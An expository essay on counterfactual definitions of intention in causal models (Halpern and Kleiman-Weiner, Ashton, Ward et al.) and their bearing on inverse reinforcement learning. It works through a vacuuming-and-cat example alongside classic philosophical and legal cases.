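# Counterfactual tests of intention in learning rewards from demonstrations

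## Intended outcomes, causal models and learning rewards from demonstrations

A counterfactual test of intention is a way to work out which results of an action the agent intended, by considering whether the agent would still have acted if a given result had not depended on the action. Lawyers and philosophers have long reasoned about people in roughly this way, and computer scientists have more recently formalized the test using causal models. It is relevant to machine learning because some systems learn what to aim for by watching people, whose actions have many results they do not care about.

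A person vacuums the living room, which cleans the floor and makes noise that drives the cat from the room. A = 1 if the person vacuums and A = 0 if the person does nothing, the only alternative. C = 1 means the floor is clean, N = 1 means there is noise, and K = 1 means the cat has left. For the person, the effort of vacuuming has a value of −1, a clean floor has a value of c, and an absent cat has a value of k. Vacuuming therefore has a total value of c + k − 1 and doing nothing has a value of 0, so the person vacuums whenever c + k > 1.

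Suppose a camera runs in this room for a few months. On days with vacuuming, the floor ends up clean and the cat leaves. On days without vacuuming, the floor stays dusty and the cat stays in the room. Three different people would produce this same footage: one who only wants a clean floor (c = 3, k = 0), one who only wants the cat out (c = 0, k = 3), and one who likes the cat's company but puts up with losing it for the sake of the floor (c = 3, k = −1). Because C and K always occur together, we can't tell from the footage which of them the person intended.

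### Intended and merely foreseen outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses of "intention": intention for the future (I intend to finish this by the end of the month), doing something intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. The third sense is the relevant one for the vacuuming, since it refers to the person's purpose in vacuuming.

The philosopher Michael Bratman supplied what is now the standard pair of cases, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints. Two bombers both want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber bombs a school so that the children's deaths will terrorize the population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door. After worrying a lot about the children, he has concluded that destroying the plant outweighs their deaths. On what Bratman calls the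 commonsense view, Terror Bomber intends to kill the children as a means to victory, while Strategic Bomber only expects to kill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that both bombers can be equally certain of causing the same number of deaths, so the difference is not one of likelihood.

An intended outcome is part of the agent's reason for acting, either as an end or as a means. A side effect is an outcome that the agent foresees and causes but that is not part of that reason. The legal philosopher Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, adds a test: if an intended effect fails to come about, the action has at least partly failed. His example is a Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his friends and killed twelve people living nearby. His plan would have failed if the wall had held, but it would have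 gone no worse if nobody had died. In the living room example, if the cat refuses to move, the person who wanted it out has failed, but it makes no difference to the person who wanted a clean floor.

Means belong on the intended side even when the agent dislikes them. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites an English case of 1960 about a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court found that he did intend to corrupt a public official, since his plan ran through the bribe. The noise of the vacuum cleaner has this role for the person who wants the cat out. Nobody in the example values noise, but that person is counting on it, whereas for the person who wants a clean floor it is a nuisance that comes with the machine. (The law also has a wider category, oblique intention, which covers side effects that the agent knew to be virtually certain.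 Here "intended" always has the narrow sense.)

In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet lists three features of intention that he takes from Bratman. An intention poses a problem about means, rules out other plans that conflict with it, and usually leads to trying. These features distinguish someone who vacuums intending the cat to leave from someone who merely expects it to leave, but only by what each would do if things went differently. If the cat sleeps through the noise, the person who intends it to leave has to think of another way to make it leave, and cannot sensibly put a bowl of tuna next to the sofa in the meantime, while the person who merely expects it to leave can carry on vacuuming. As long as the cat bolts at the first sound, the two people behave alike.

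Two criticisms of the distinction between intended and foreseen outcomes also apply to its formal versions. The first is the "problem of closeness", which is that some harms are so closely tied to the agent's means that it is hard to say whether the agent intends them or only foresees them. A formal model does not solve this problem, because whoever builds it decides which outcomes get their own variables, and therefore which outcomes can occur without each other in the model. The second comes from Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more willing to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. This makes everyday judgments about bombers and trolleys unreliable evidence for or against a definition of intention. Examples about vacuuming largely avoid this bias, because few people have moral feelings about vacuuming.

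Peet himself draws a more radical conclusion, that a person intends an outcome only relative to some alternative. In his example, a man pumping poisonous gas into a house for money discovers a family inside and keeps pumping. Peet would say that the man intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but not that he intends to kill them rather than let them live. The vacuuming case has only one alternative action, so we can set this complication aside for now.

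### The example as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each of which has an equation that computes its value from its causes and from background factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: the background factors, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model explains; one function for each of these variables; and a probability distribution over the background factors. For the living room, three background factors are enough. H = 1 if the person takes up the machine that day, F = 1 if the filter of the machine is clear, and E = 1 if the cat can hear. The equations are:

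- A = H (the person vacuums or does not)
- N = A (the machine makes noise when it runs)
- C = A × F (vacuuming cleans the floor if the filter is clear)
- K = N × E (noise drives the cat out if the cat can hear it)

What the person gets out of it is c × C + k × K − A.

A setting, which some authors call a context, assigns a value to every background factor. Given a setting, the equations determine everything else in turn. With H = 1, F = 1 and E = 1, the person vacuums, there is noise, the floor gets clean and the cat leaves. With a clogged filter (H = 1, F = 0, E = 1), the cat leaves and the floor stays dusty. Three factors with two values each make eight settings, but the camera has recorded only two of them, because the filter was clear and the cat could hear on every recorded day.

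An intervention replaces a variable's equation, for instance with a fixed value, and leaves the other equations unchanged. If someone fits the machine with a perfect silencer, N = A becomes N = 0. The person vacuums and the floor gets clean, but the cat stays. If someone plays a recording of a vacuum cleaner on a day without vacuuming, N = A becomes N = 1, and the cat leaves a dusty room. In both cases C and K differ, which they never do in the footage. An intervention can also replace the equation for K directly. K = 1 would describe a day when a neighbour has taken the cat, and K = 0 a day when a shut door keeps the cat in.

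The equation A = H is a stopgap. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take the same approach to the trolley problem, in which an agent can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. A background factor determines the action, and the equations describe only what follows from it. This is enough to compute consequences, but it leaves out why the agent acts. With A = H, the person would go on vacuuming just as often if the neighbour took the cat away for good, but a person whose only aim was to get the cat out presumably would not. Questions about intention are questions about how A depends on the rest of the model, and answering them requires either an assumption about how the person chooses or evidence of how they do.

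MacDermott, Fox and colleagues make this dependence central to their account of agency. In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, a Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the grass were replaced with a type that needs less water, he might change his watering habits. In their view, to act for a reason is to adapt in this way.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

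Causal questions about the living room come in three kinds, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged in a hierarchy. Bareinboim and colleagues match them to the everyday activities of seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing concerns what goes together in the data. Suppose the person vacuums on 30 of 100 recorded days. Learning that the cat is out raises the chance that the floor is clean from 30 percent to 100 percent. Observation alone establishes this, but it doesn't show what causes what.

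Doing concerns what happens under an intervention. If somebody carries the cat out each morning without the person noticing, the floor is still clean on only 30 days in 100, because moving the cat does not clean the floor. A randomized experiment would measure this rate, and it can sometimes be inferred from observations combined with causal assumptions.

Imagining concerns what would have happened in a particular case. Last Tuesday the person vacuumed and the cat left. Would the cat have stayed if the person had done nothing? *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the procedure as conditioning and then intervening. We first infer the setting from what happened on Tuesday. The cat left when the noise began, so it could hear, and E = 1. We then keep that setting, replace the equation for A with A = 0, and compute again. There is no noise, K = 0, and the cat would have stayed.

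Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which all three questions have different answers. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Doctors give a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have in this population. Of the patients who took the drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who did not, so the drug looks effective. But only 25 percent would survive if a health official gave it to everybody, and 40 percent would survive if nobody took it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others, and the doctors happened to give it mainly to people it helps. The imagining question is whether the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived if they had taken it. In the model, about 2 percent of them would have.

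No experiment can check that last figure directly, since nobody can bring these patients back and treat them. The same problem arises in cases that don't involve death. For example, one cat might leave the room on half of all days, whatever it hears, while another flees noise on half of all days and flees silence on the other half. An experimenter who switches the noise on and off at random will find that each cat leaves half the time in both conditions. But on a noisy day when both cats left, the first would still have left if it had been quiet, while the second would have stayed. Only the structural equations distinguish the two cats. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short summary of Pearl's scheme, notes that computing such counterfactual answers requires structural equations or at least some knowledge of their properties.

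Roughly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention is that an agent who acts intends an outcome if the agent would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. Whether this was true of the person last Tuesday is an imagining question. The test can also be applied to the person's habits, by asking how often this person would vacuum in a house where the cat was always away. That is a doing question, which an experiment could in principle answer. Neither question is about what goes together in the footage.

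### Learning a reward by watching

In machine learning, the standard way to describe someone who acts over time is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward, a number for how good it is to be in a state or to take an action there. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The living room has four states, since the floor is either clean or dusty and the cat is either in or out. From "dusty floor, cat in", vacuuming leads to "clean floor, cat out", and doing nothing leaves the state unchanged. The reward is the same sum as before, c × C + k × K − A.

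A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probability, in each situation, for example "vacuum when the floor is dusty and the cat is in". A trajectory is a record of the states and actions in order, which is roughly what the camera produces. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy that collects a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it, infers an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour the learner has on record.

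Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) is one of the field's founding papers. They wanted to learn skills from experts and to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing. They gave algorithms for the case where the learner knows the whole policy and for the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of trajectories. They also identified a problem the field still faces, which they call degeneracy, where a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. To address it, they used a heuristic that prefers rewards under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible.

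Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. The reward here has the same form, with the clean floor, the absent cat and the effort as features, and the learner has to find the weights c and k. Even if the learner knows that effort has a weight of −1, it can infer only that c + k is at least 1 from a day when a person who chooses well vacuums.

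How much this matters depends on whether the learner has to act in conditions that differ from the demonstration. A household robot working in the same room with the same loud machine can copy the person and will please all three of the people described at the start. If the robot has a silent vacuum cleaner, or the cat is spending the week at the neighbour's, the robot has to know what the person intended the vacuuming to achieve.

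A passive learner receives recorded trajectories and cannot change the demonstrator's environment. In the usual setting, as described in Parr's (2024) lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, the learner watches an agent act, may know how actions change the state, typically does not know the reward, and assumes that the expert acts at least nearly optimally. The learner may thus know enough about filters, noise and cats to compute what a silenced vacuum cleaner would do to the room. But it cannot install the silencer and watch whether the person still vacuums. It also cannot send the cat next door, so unless someone happened to do that during the recording, it has no record of how the person behaves without the cat there.

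Researchers in causal inference have a standard way to set up problems like this one. Bareinboim (2025) describes an engine that takes a causal question, assumptions and data, and determines whether the assumptions and data are enough to compute an answer. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. For the person with the vacuum cleaner, the causal question is whether they would still vacuum if vacuuming had no effect on whether the cat left, and the data are trajectories. Can a passive learner estimate the answer from these trajectories, and under what assumptions, or would it need interventions that it never sees?

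## How intention is defined by fixing an outcome in a causal model

If we knew what the person with the vacuum cleaner believed and wanted, we could work out without an experiment whether they would still vacuum if it made no difference to the cat. To define intention, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly hold an outcome fixed in the causal model and compute what a rational agent would then do. If the agent no longer has a motive for the act, the outcome was part of the reason for it.

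### What the agent believes and wants

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention relative to an agent's epistemic state, which consists of the causal models and settings the agent considers possible, a probability for each combination of model and setting, and a utility function. The agent can therefore be unsure about the equations as well as the circumstances. The person in the living room might not know whether the filter is clear (part of the setting), or whether cats flee the machine's noise or its smell (part of the equations). The utility function assigns a number to every world, meaning every complete assignment of values to the variables that the model explains.

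The definition of intention uses the probabilities the agent holds before acting. For blame, the paper also allows the probabilities the agent ought to have held, so a drunk driver can be blamed even if he sincerely thought an accident was unlikely. The definition of intention also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which is the assumption about how the person chooses that was missing from the equation A = H.

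On this account, an agent intended an *action* if at least one other action was possible and none had a higher expected utility. The first condition excludes seizures, since a person having one could not have done otherwise. The second deals with a puzzle by the philosopher Chisholm, in which a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Although the man wanted his uncle dead and killed him, he did not intend to run the pedestrian over, because he thought the pedestrian was almost certainly someone else and would have preferred not to hit anyone.

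Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, objects that the utility function has to cover worlds that make no sense to the agent. His main example is a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance money. To apply the definition, we need to know how much the man would value a payout if the plane had never exploded. Ashton suspects that a utility function that includes this value already contains causal information. The living room example is easier, because floors can get clean and cats can leave in many ways, and we can easily imagine how much the person would value a clean floor that nobody had vacuumed.

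A more basic difficulty for someone learning a reward from footage is that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires c and k to determine what an agent intended. The learner doesn't know c and k, and was hoping to use intention to help find them.

### Intending to affect a variable

Suppose the agent does a, and O is a set of one or more variables. The reference set REF(a) contains the alternative actions we compare with a. The expected utility of doing a is U(a), and U(a′; O as under a) is the expected utility of doing a′ instead while the variables in O keep the values that a would have given them in each setting. Anything downstream of O adjusts to those values.

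Definition 4.4 of the paper is then as follows. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if there is a set O′, containing everything in O and possibly more, such that:

- (a) U(a) ≤ U(a′; O′ as under a) for at least one a′ in REF(a), and
- (b) U(a) > U(a′; O* as under a) for every a′ in REF(a) and every strict subset O* of O′.

Condition (a) requires that if the effects on O′ were guaranteed, some alternative would be at least as good as action a, so the agent would no longer need a. Condition (b) requires O′ to be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of it satisfies condition (a). Without condition (b), we could add any side effect to the outcome the agent cares about, and the enlarged set would still satisfy condition (a).

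If the filter is clear and the cat can hear, vacuuming is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to a person with c = 3 and k = 0. If the floor were going to be clean anyway, doing nothing would be worth 3, so condition (a) holds for {C}. The only strict subset of {C} is the empty set, which leaves the choice between vacuuming for 2 and doing nothing for 0, so condition (b) also holds and the person intends to affect the floor. If the cat were going to be out anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, and the person would vacuum. The pair {C, K} passes condition (a) but fails condition (b), because {C} is enough by itself. The cat's departure and the noise are both side effects.

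For the person with c = 0 and k = 3, the verdicts on floor and cat are reversed, and the noise counts as intended. If there were going to be noise anyway, perhaps from a recording, the cat would leave, so doing nothing would be worth 3 and vacuuming only 2. Fixing a variable also adjusts everything downstream of it, so the definition counts means as intended as well as ends, even when the agent sees no value in the means.

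O′ can be larger than O because of cases like the following. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Jail would cost him 200, but in this example he is sure he will get away with it. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, the same as planting the bomb, and a tie satisfies condition (a). So Louis intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's.

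Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to Louis. If only one of Rufus and Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. By a test that takes one outcome at a time, he would therefore have intended neither death, which is absurd. If both deaths were guaranteed, he would gain nothing from the bomb, but guaranteeing only one would still leave him a reason to plant it. So {Rufus dies, Sibella dies} is a minimal set, and he intends both deaths.

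A person with c = k = 3 is in the same position as Louis. Vacuuming is worth 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Doing nothing is worth 3 if the floor is going to be clean anyway, 3 if the cat is going to be out anyway, and 6 if both are. This person intends both outcomes, and also intends the noise as a means of getting the cat out. Searching through sets of outcomes takes a lot of computation in large models, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is intractable. They expect it to be manageable in practice, since only a few outcomes usually matter to an agent and one can cap the size of the sets.

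### The choice of alternatives

With only two possible actions, the reference set must be the action not taken. With three or more, including all the other actions gives odd results. A philanthropist, Daniel, can fund program 1, which supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, fund program 2, which supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Each school and each clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either program costs him 1. Program 1 is therefore worth 8, program 2 is worth 6, and doing nothing is worth 0. He picks program 1, and we would expect to find that he intends to support both schools and clinics.

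Suppose the reference set contains both program 2 and doing nothing. If the 5 schools were going to get support anyway, program 2 would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and Daniel would switch to it. If the 4 clinics were going to get support anyway, program 2 would be worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, and he would stay with program 1. So {schools} is a minimal set, and supporting the clinics counts as a side effect. Leaving program 2 out of the reference set avoids this problem. Doing nothing is then worth 5 if the schools are guaranteed support and 4 if the clinics are, both less than the 8 that program 1 is worth. It is worth 9 only if both are guaranteed, so Daniel intends to support both.

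Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that a free choice of reference set can look ad hoc, but they think there are principled ways to choose it. People often compare an action with doing nothing, or with what everyone expects of them. If the agent took that default action, the reference set must include a different one. Sometimes the morally expected action belongs there too. Someone who saves one stranger rather than two because saving two would ruin his new shoes intends to spare the shoes, but the definition gives this result only if saving two is in the reference set.

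Another of their examples fits Peet's view that people intend an outcome only relative to some alternative. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend instead of one that pays $1,000 and pleases his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

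The same happens in the vacuuming example when we add a third action, sweeping, which cleans the floor silently for the same effort as vacuuming. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the person with c = k = 3 still intends both outcomes. If it also contains sweeping, this person intends only the cat's absence. With the cat's absence guaranteed, sweeping is worth 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, which ties with vacuuming, but with the clean floor guaranteed, neither alternative is worth more than 3. For the person with c = 3 and k = 0, sweeping is as good as vacuuming before we fix anything, so no non-empty set is minimal and this person intends no outcome by vacuuming.

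This is a problem for inferring intentions from recorded behaviour. Even if we know c and k exactly, whether an outcome counts as intended depends on which alternatives we use, and a recording shows what the person did but not what they might have compared it with.

### Intending a particular value

An agent can act to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. For example, a doctor removes part of a lung cancer patient's lung because this is the only hope of saving the patient. The patient dies. The doctor operated to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

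Definition 4.8 therefore adds two conditions to the requirement that the agent intends to affect O by doing a. To intend to bring about O = o, the agent must also give positive probability to a setting in which a leads to O = o, and no other value of O that a might lead to can have a higher expected utility. The probability condition excludes results that the agent thinks impossible. The utility condition distinguishes the intended cure from the unintended death.

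Suppose the person with c = 3 and k = 0 thinks the filter is clear with probability 0.8. Vacuuming is then worth 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4. To test whether the person intends to affect the floor, we give the floor whatever state vacuuming would have produced, so it is clean in the settings where the filter is clear and dusty in the others. Doing nothing is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is more than 1.4, so the person intends to affect C. Both values of C are possible results and C = 1 is the better one, so the person intends a clean floor, even if the filter turns out to be clogged and the floor stays dusty.

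The requirement that the intended value be the best possible one is rather strict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say it sounds odd to describe someone who buys a lottery ticket as intending to win $5,000,000, and that "hopes" would be the better word. They add that we might count any reasonably good result as hoped for, such as any prize over $10,000. Ashton makes a similar complaint about intention itself, since an agent may aim for something good enough rather than the best. These objections do not affect the vacuuming example, because C and K have only two values each.

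### Guaranteeing an outcome or blocking it

The informal test was that the agent would not have acted if the act had made no difference to the outcome. An act can make no difference either because the outcome would happen anyway or because the act can no longer produce it. For example, vacuuming makes no difference to whether the cat is in the room if a neighbour has taken the cat for the week, or if a shut door keeps the cat in.

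Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples mix guaranteeing an outcome with blocking it. When they imagine that the bomb has no effect on whether Rufus lives, they suggest that he might be about to die of a heart attack or might be wearing a bomb-proof vest. The heart attack guarantees his death, while the vest blocks the bomb from causing it. Their formal definition uses only guarantees, but they use a blocking test to explain why someone who diverts a trolley onto a side track does not intend to kill the man standing there. They point out that the agent would have pulled the lever even if the man had not died.

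An earlier definition, by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in 2015, has the same ambiguity. It uses influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes for decisions and utilities. The 2018 paper presents this definition as a guarantee test, which fixes a minimal set of nodes so that another action becomes at least as good. Ashton finds the original wording ambiguous and restates it as a blocking test, which forbids a node from taking the value it has in the agent's best foreseen outcome. If the best policy then changes, the agent intended that value.

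Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, use blocking throughout. For example, someone who smokes for pleasure would stop if smoking gave no pleasure, but would continue if it left no tar in the lungs. They assume that the agent responds to the state of the world by some fixed rule and knows the true causal structure, but not that it is rational. For cases where the agent's beliefs matter, they refer to *Intents in Actions* by Halpern and Friedenberg (2025).

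For an agent whose utilities add up, the two tests agree. Suppose the person gets c × C + k × K − A, and we hold C at some fixed value. The term c × C then contributes the same amount whether or not the person vacuums, so vacuuming is better exactly when k is greater than 1. It makes no difference whether we held C at 1 or at 0. (This relies on C not changing how vacuuming affects anything else that the person values.)

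Preferences aren't always additive, though. Suppose the person wants to keep the cat from rolling in the dust. Either a clean floor or an absent cat would prevent this, so the person gets 3 × max(C, K) − A. Or suppose a visitor allergic to dust and cats is coming, and the room is useless unless it is free of both. The person then gets 3 × C × K − A. The two tests give opposite answers in these cases, as the following table shows for the clean floor.

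| The person gets | Floor clean in any case | Floor dusty in any case | Intended under Definition 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × C − A | vacuuming 2, nothing 3: stops | vacuuming −1, nothing 0: stops | clean floor |
| 3 × C + 3 × K − A | vacuuming 5, nothing 3: vacuums | vacuuming 2, nothing 0: vacuums | clean floor and absent cat |
| 3 × max(C, K) − A | vacuuming 2, nothing 3: stops | vacuuming 2, nothing 0: vacuums | clean floor and absent cat |
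| 3 × C × K − A | vacuuming 2, nothing 0: vacuums | vacuuming −1, nothing 0: stops | clean floor and absent cat |

(The last column leaves out the noise, which is a means in the lower three rows.)

In the case of the dusty cat, guaranteeing a clean floor stops the person from vacuuming, because a clean floor is enough by itself. Blocking the clean floor doesn't stop them, because the noise still drives the cat away from the dust. In the case of the visitor, guaranteeing a clean floor changes nothing, because the cat still has to go, but blocking the clean floor makes vacuuming pointless. A single experiment on one outcome can therefore mislead in either direction. For example, a person who keeps vacuuming after a cleaning service has taken over the floor may still care about the floor.

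Looking for minimal sets of outcomes corrects this in all four rows. Under Definition 4.4, the last three people intend both outcomes. We get the same verdicts if we look instead for the smallest sets of outcomes whose *blocking* would stop the act. We have to block both outcomes at once in the case of the dusty cat, but either one is enough in the case of the visitor. An experimenter could use either test here, but would need to be able to try every combination of outcomes.

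Duff's test, which counts an effect as intended if the act would at least partly fail without it, gives another pattern. For the person with c = k = 3, vacuuming partly fails if the cat sleeps through the noise, so the test counts both outcomes as intended without any search through sets. With the visitor on the way, vacuuming fails at least partly if the floor stays dusty or the cat stays. In the case of the dusty cat, a floor that stays dusty is not a failure as long as the cat has left. Duff's test thus agrees with blocking in the two cases where utilities don't add up, and differs from both single-outcome tests in the additive case. It differs because guaranteeing and blocking are about the decision to act, whereas Duff's test is about how the act turned out, and a person can have good reason to go ahead with a plan that will only half succeed.

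An act can yield less utility than expected without failing, so failure should not be translated as a loss of utility. Suppose someone with c = 3 and k = 0.5 vacuums to clean the floor and finds it mildly pleasant to have the cat out of the way. If the cat stays, this person gets a little less than expected, but the vacuuming has hardly failed. The cat's departure is also a side effect under Definition 4.4, because with a clean floor guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 3 and vacuuming only 2.5. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) summarizes Duff's full account in three parts: the agent wants the outcome, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Someone who merely enjoys the cat's absence wants it and believes that vacuuming might cause it, but does not vacuum because of that belief. We therefore already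 need some idea of why a person acted to tell whether the act failed or was only disappointing.

### The choice of variables

The verdict also depends on the choices of whoever builds the model. In the loop variant of the trolley problem, pulling a lever sends the trolley onto a side track that rejoins the main track before reaching the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the side track. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first model this with three variables, for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying, and the trolley stopping in time, where the hit causes both the death and the stop. If the trolley were going to hit the man anyway, it would stop anyway, and the agent would have no reason to pull the lever. If the man were going to die anyway without being hit, the five would still be in danger, and the agent would still pull it. So in this model the agent intends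 to hit the man but does not intend to kill him.

If the model has no separate variable for the hit, and the death itself stops the trolley, then guaranteeing the death saves the five, so the agent intends to kill. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, this smaller model suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The problem of closeness therefore arises again, because the right choice of variables depends partly on the agent's mind.

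Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit Sander Beckers with an example showing that the trouble also arises in cases without harm. A student can study, which lowers her utility by 1. Studying leads to good grades, which add 10, and good grades lead to a job, which adds another 10. Either would be reason enough to study, so we would like to find that she intends both. If she were going to get the job anyway, her utility would be 19 if she studied and 10 if she didn't, so she would still study. But if she were going to get good grades anyway, the job would follow, and her utility would be 19 if she studied and 20 if she didn't, so she would not study. The grades alone therefore form a minimal set, and the definition leaves out the job. To include it, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. If she values the grades for that feeling, then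 guaranteeing both the feeling and the job removes her reason to study, while guaranteeing only one of them does not. Under the definition, she then intends the grades, the feeling and the job.

The path from noise to cat in the living room has the same form. Suppose someone enjoys the noise of the vacuum (worth 3) and also wants the cat out (worth 3). Guaranteeing the noise also guarantees that the cat leaves, so doing nothing would be worth 6 and vacuuming 5. The definition therefore treats the cat's departure as a side effect, even though this person would have vacuumed for that alone. If the model includes a separate variable for the enjoyment of the noise, the departure counts as intended. Both models describe the same events in the room, so we couldn't use a recording to choose between them. It seems hard to defend a definition of intention that depends so much on which variables the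 modeller includes, although the repair at least follows a rule, which is to give means and ends separate variables wherever the agent values both.

### Requirements from the law

Ashton starts from criminal law, where a court may one day have to decide whether an algorithm intended a harm. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* lists twelve requirements for a definition, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition meets many of them. The agent must have been free to do otherwise, must be able to foresee the result as an effect of the act, and must be judged by its own beliefs. Intent must not depend on success. It must also not depend on good odds, since otherwise an assassin who made a nearly impossible shot could claim not to have intended the killing. Under Definition 4.8 the assassin did intend it, because any positive probability of success is enough. However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's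 remarks about hoping to win the lottery show that they were less comfortable than the law is with treating very unlikely outcomes as intended.

Ashton also requires that an agent who intends an end intend the necessary means. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which tests intention by how an agent adapts, checks its own definition against this requirement. Another requirement is that an agent who intends a result that depends on its future actions be committed to those actions, not merely have a plan for them. Definition 4.4 has no such requirement, since it evaluates one choice at a time.

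Ashton's own definition of direct intent requires that the agent aimed at the result, but it includes a clause that would be convenient for a passive learner. We may infer the aim if the agent could have taken another action that was foreseeably less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this clause as what courts do, since they cannot observe anyone's aims directly. If someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head, we infer the purpose from the act. In the living room, however, doing nothing was always less likely to drive the cat out. The clause therefore counts the cat's departure as directly intended by everyone who vacuums, even someone who likes the cat's company and puts up with losing it. The inference works for the shooting because that act has few innocent purposes, but it cannot separate intended effects from accepted side effects in the case of vacuuming.

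Ashton also extends Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to the law's wider category of oblique intent, which includes some side effects. The man who bombs his own plane might value the payout at 100, the afternoon's shopping he would otherwise do at 1, and the passengers' deaths at −50. The bomb is then worth 50 to him. If the payout were going to come anyway, shopping would be worth 101 and he would go shopping instead, so he intends the payout. If the plane were going to explode anyway, the payout and the deaths would follow and shopping would be worth 51, so he intends the explosion as a means. If the passengers were going to die anyway, with no explosion and no payout, shopping would be worth −49 and he would still plant the bomb, so he does not directly intend their deaths.

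Ashton's extension closes this loophole with a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. An agent who directly intends one outcome obliquely intends a separate outcome if the act makes its probability exceed the threshold, or if its probability would exceed the threshold given that the agent gets what they directly intended. The second condition covers unreliable bombs. If a bomb has only a 1.5 percent chance of going off, the passengers will probably live. But if the owner collects his money, they are certain to be dead, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

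This definition uses the agent's utilities only to identify the directly intended outcome. Someone who knew the equations for the living room could apply it to the footage without knowing c or k, because vacuuming on the recorded days is certain to result in both a clean floor and an absent cat. Each person who vacuums in the footage to get one outcome therefore intends the other at least obliquely. A court that accepts either kind of intent would not need to find out which outcome the person was aiming for, but a robot with a silent vacuum cleaner would.

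## How intention is tested by watching an agent adapt to an intervention

The robot with the silent vacuum cleaner has to find out which outcome the person was aiming for, but it can use Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition only if it already knows c and k. We don't need c and k if we can change the room and watch what the person does next. Suppose a cleaning service starts doing the floor every morning. If the person stops vacuuming, they were presumably doing it to get a clean floor, but if they carry on, they still have some reason to vacuum.

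Ward, MacDermott, Belardinelli, Toni and Everitt turn this idea into a formal test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They first improve the definition for an agent whose beliefs and utilities we know. They then define intention using only changes in the agent's behaviour, and prove that the two definitions agree for an ideal agent.

### Intending an outcome in some settings only

Ward and colleagues add utility variables and decision variables to a structural causal model. A utility variable represents the utility the agent receives, and a decision variable has no equation until the agent chooses a policy. In the living room example, the person's policy replaces the placeholder equation A = H.

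In the definition, we guarantee an outcome only in chosen settings and leave the equations alone in all others. U(π) is the expected utility of following policy π, and U(π′; Y as under π in W) is the expected utility of following π′ instead while the variables in Y keep the values that π would have given them in the settings W. (Each variable in Y can have its own set of settings.) Under Definition 6 of the paper, the agent intentionally causes the outcome of O in setting e by following π if there is a set Y containing O, with e among the settings chosen for O, such that:

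- U(π) ≤ U(π′; Y as under π in W) for at least one policy π′ in the reference set, and
- no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

In the earlier example, the person with c = 3 and k = 0 thinks the filter is clear with probability 0.8, so vacuuming is worth 1.4. Guaranteeing a clean floor on the days with a clear filter is enough to satisfy the inequality. Adding the days with a clogged filter changes nothing, because vacuuming would have left the floor dusty on those days anyway. The person therefore intentionally causes the clean floor when the filter is clear, but not the dusty floor when it is clogged. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner needed a second definition to distinguish these two results, and Ward and colleagues find two faults in that definition.

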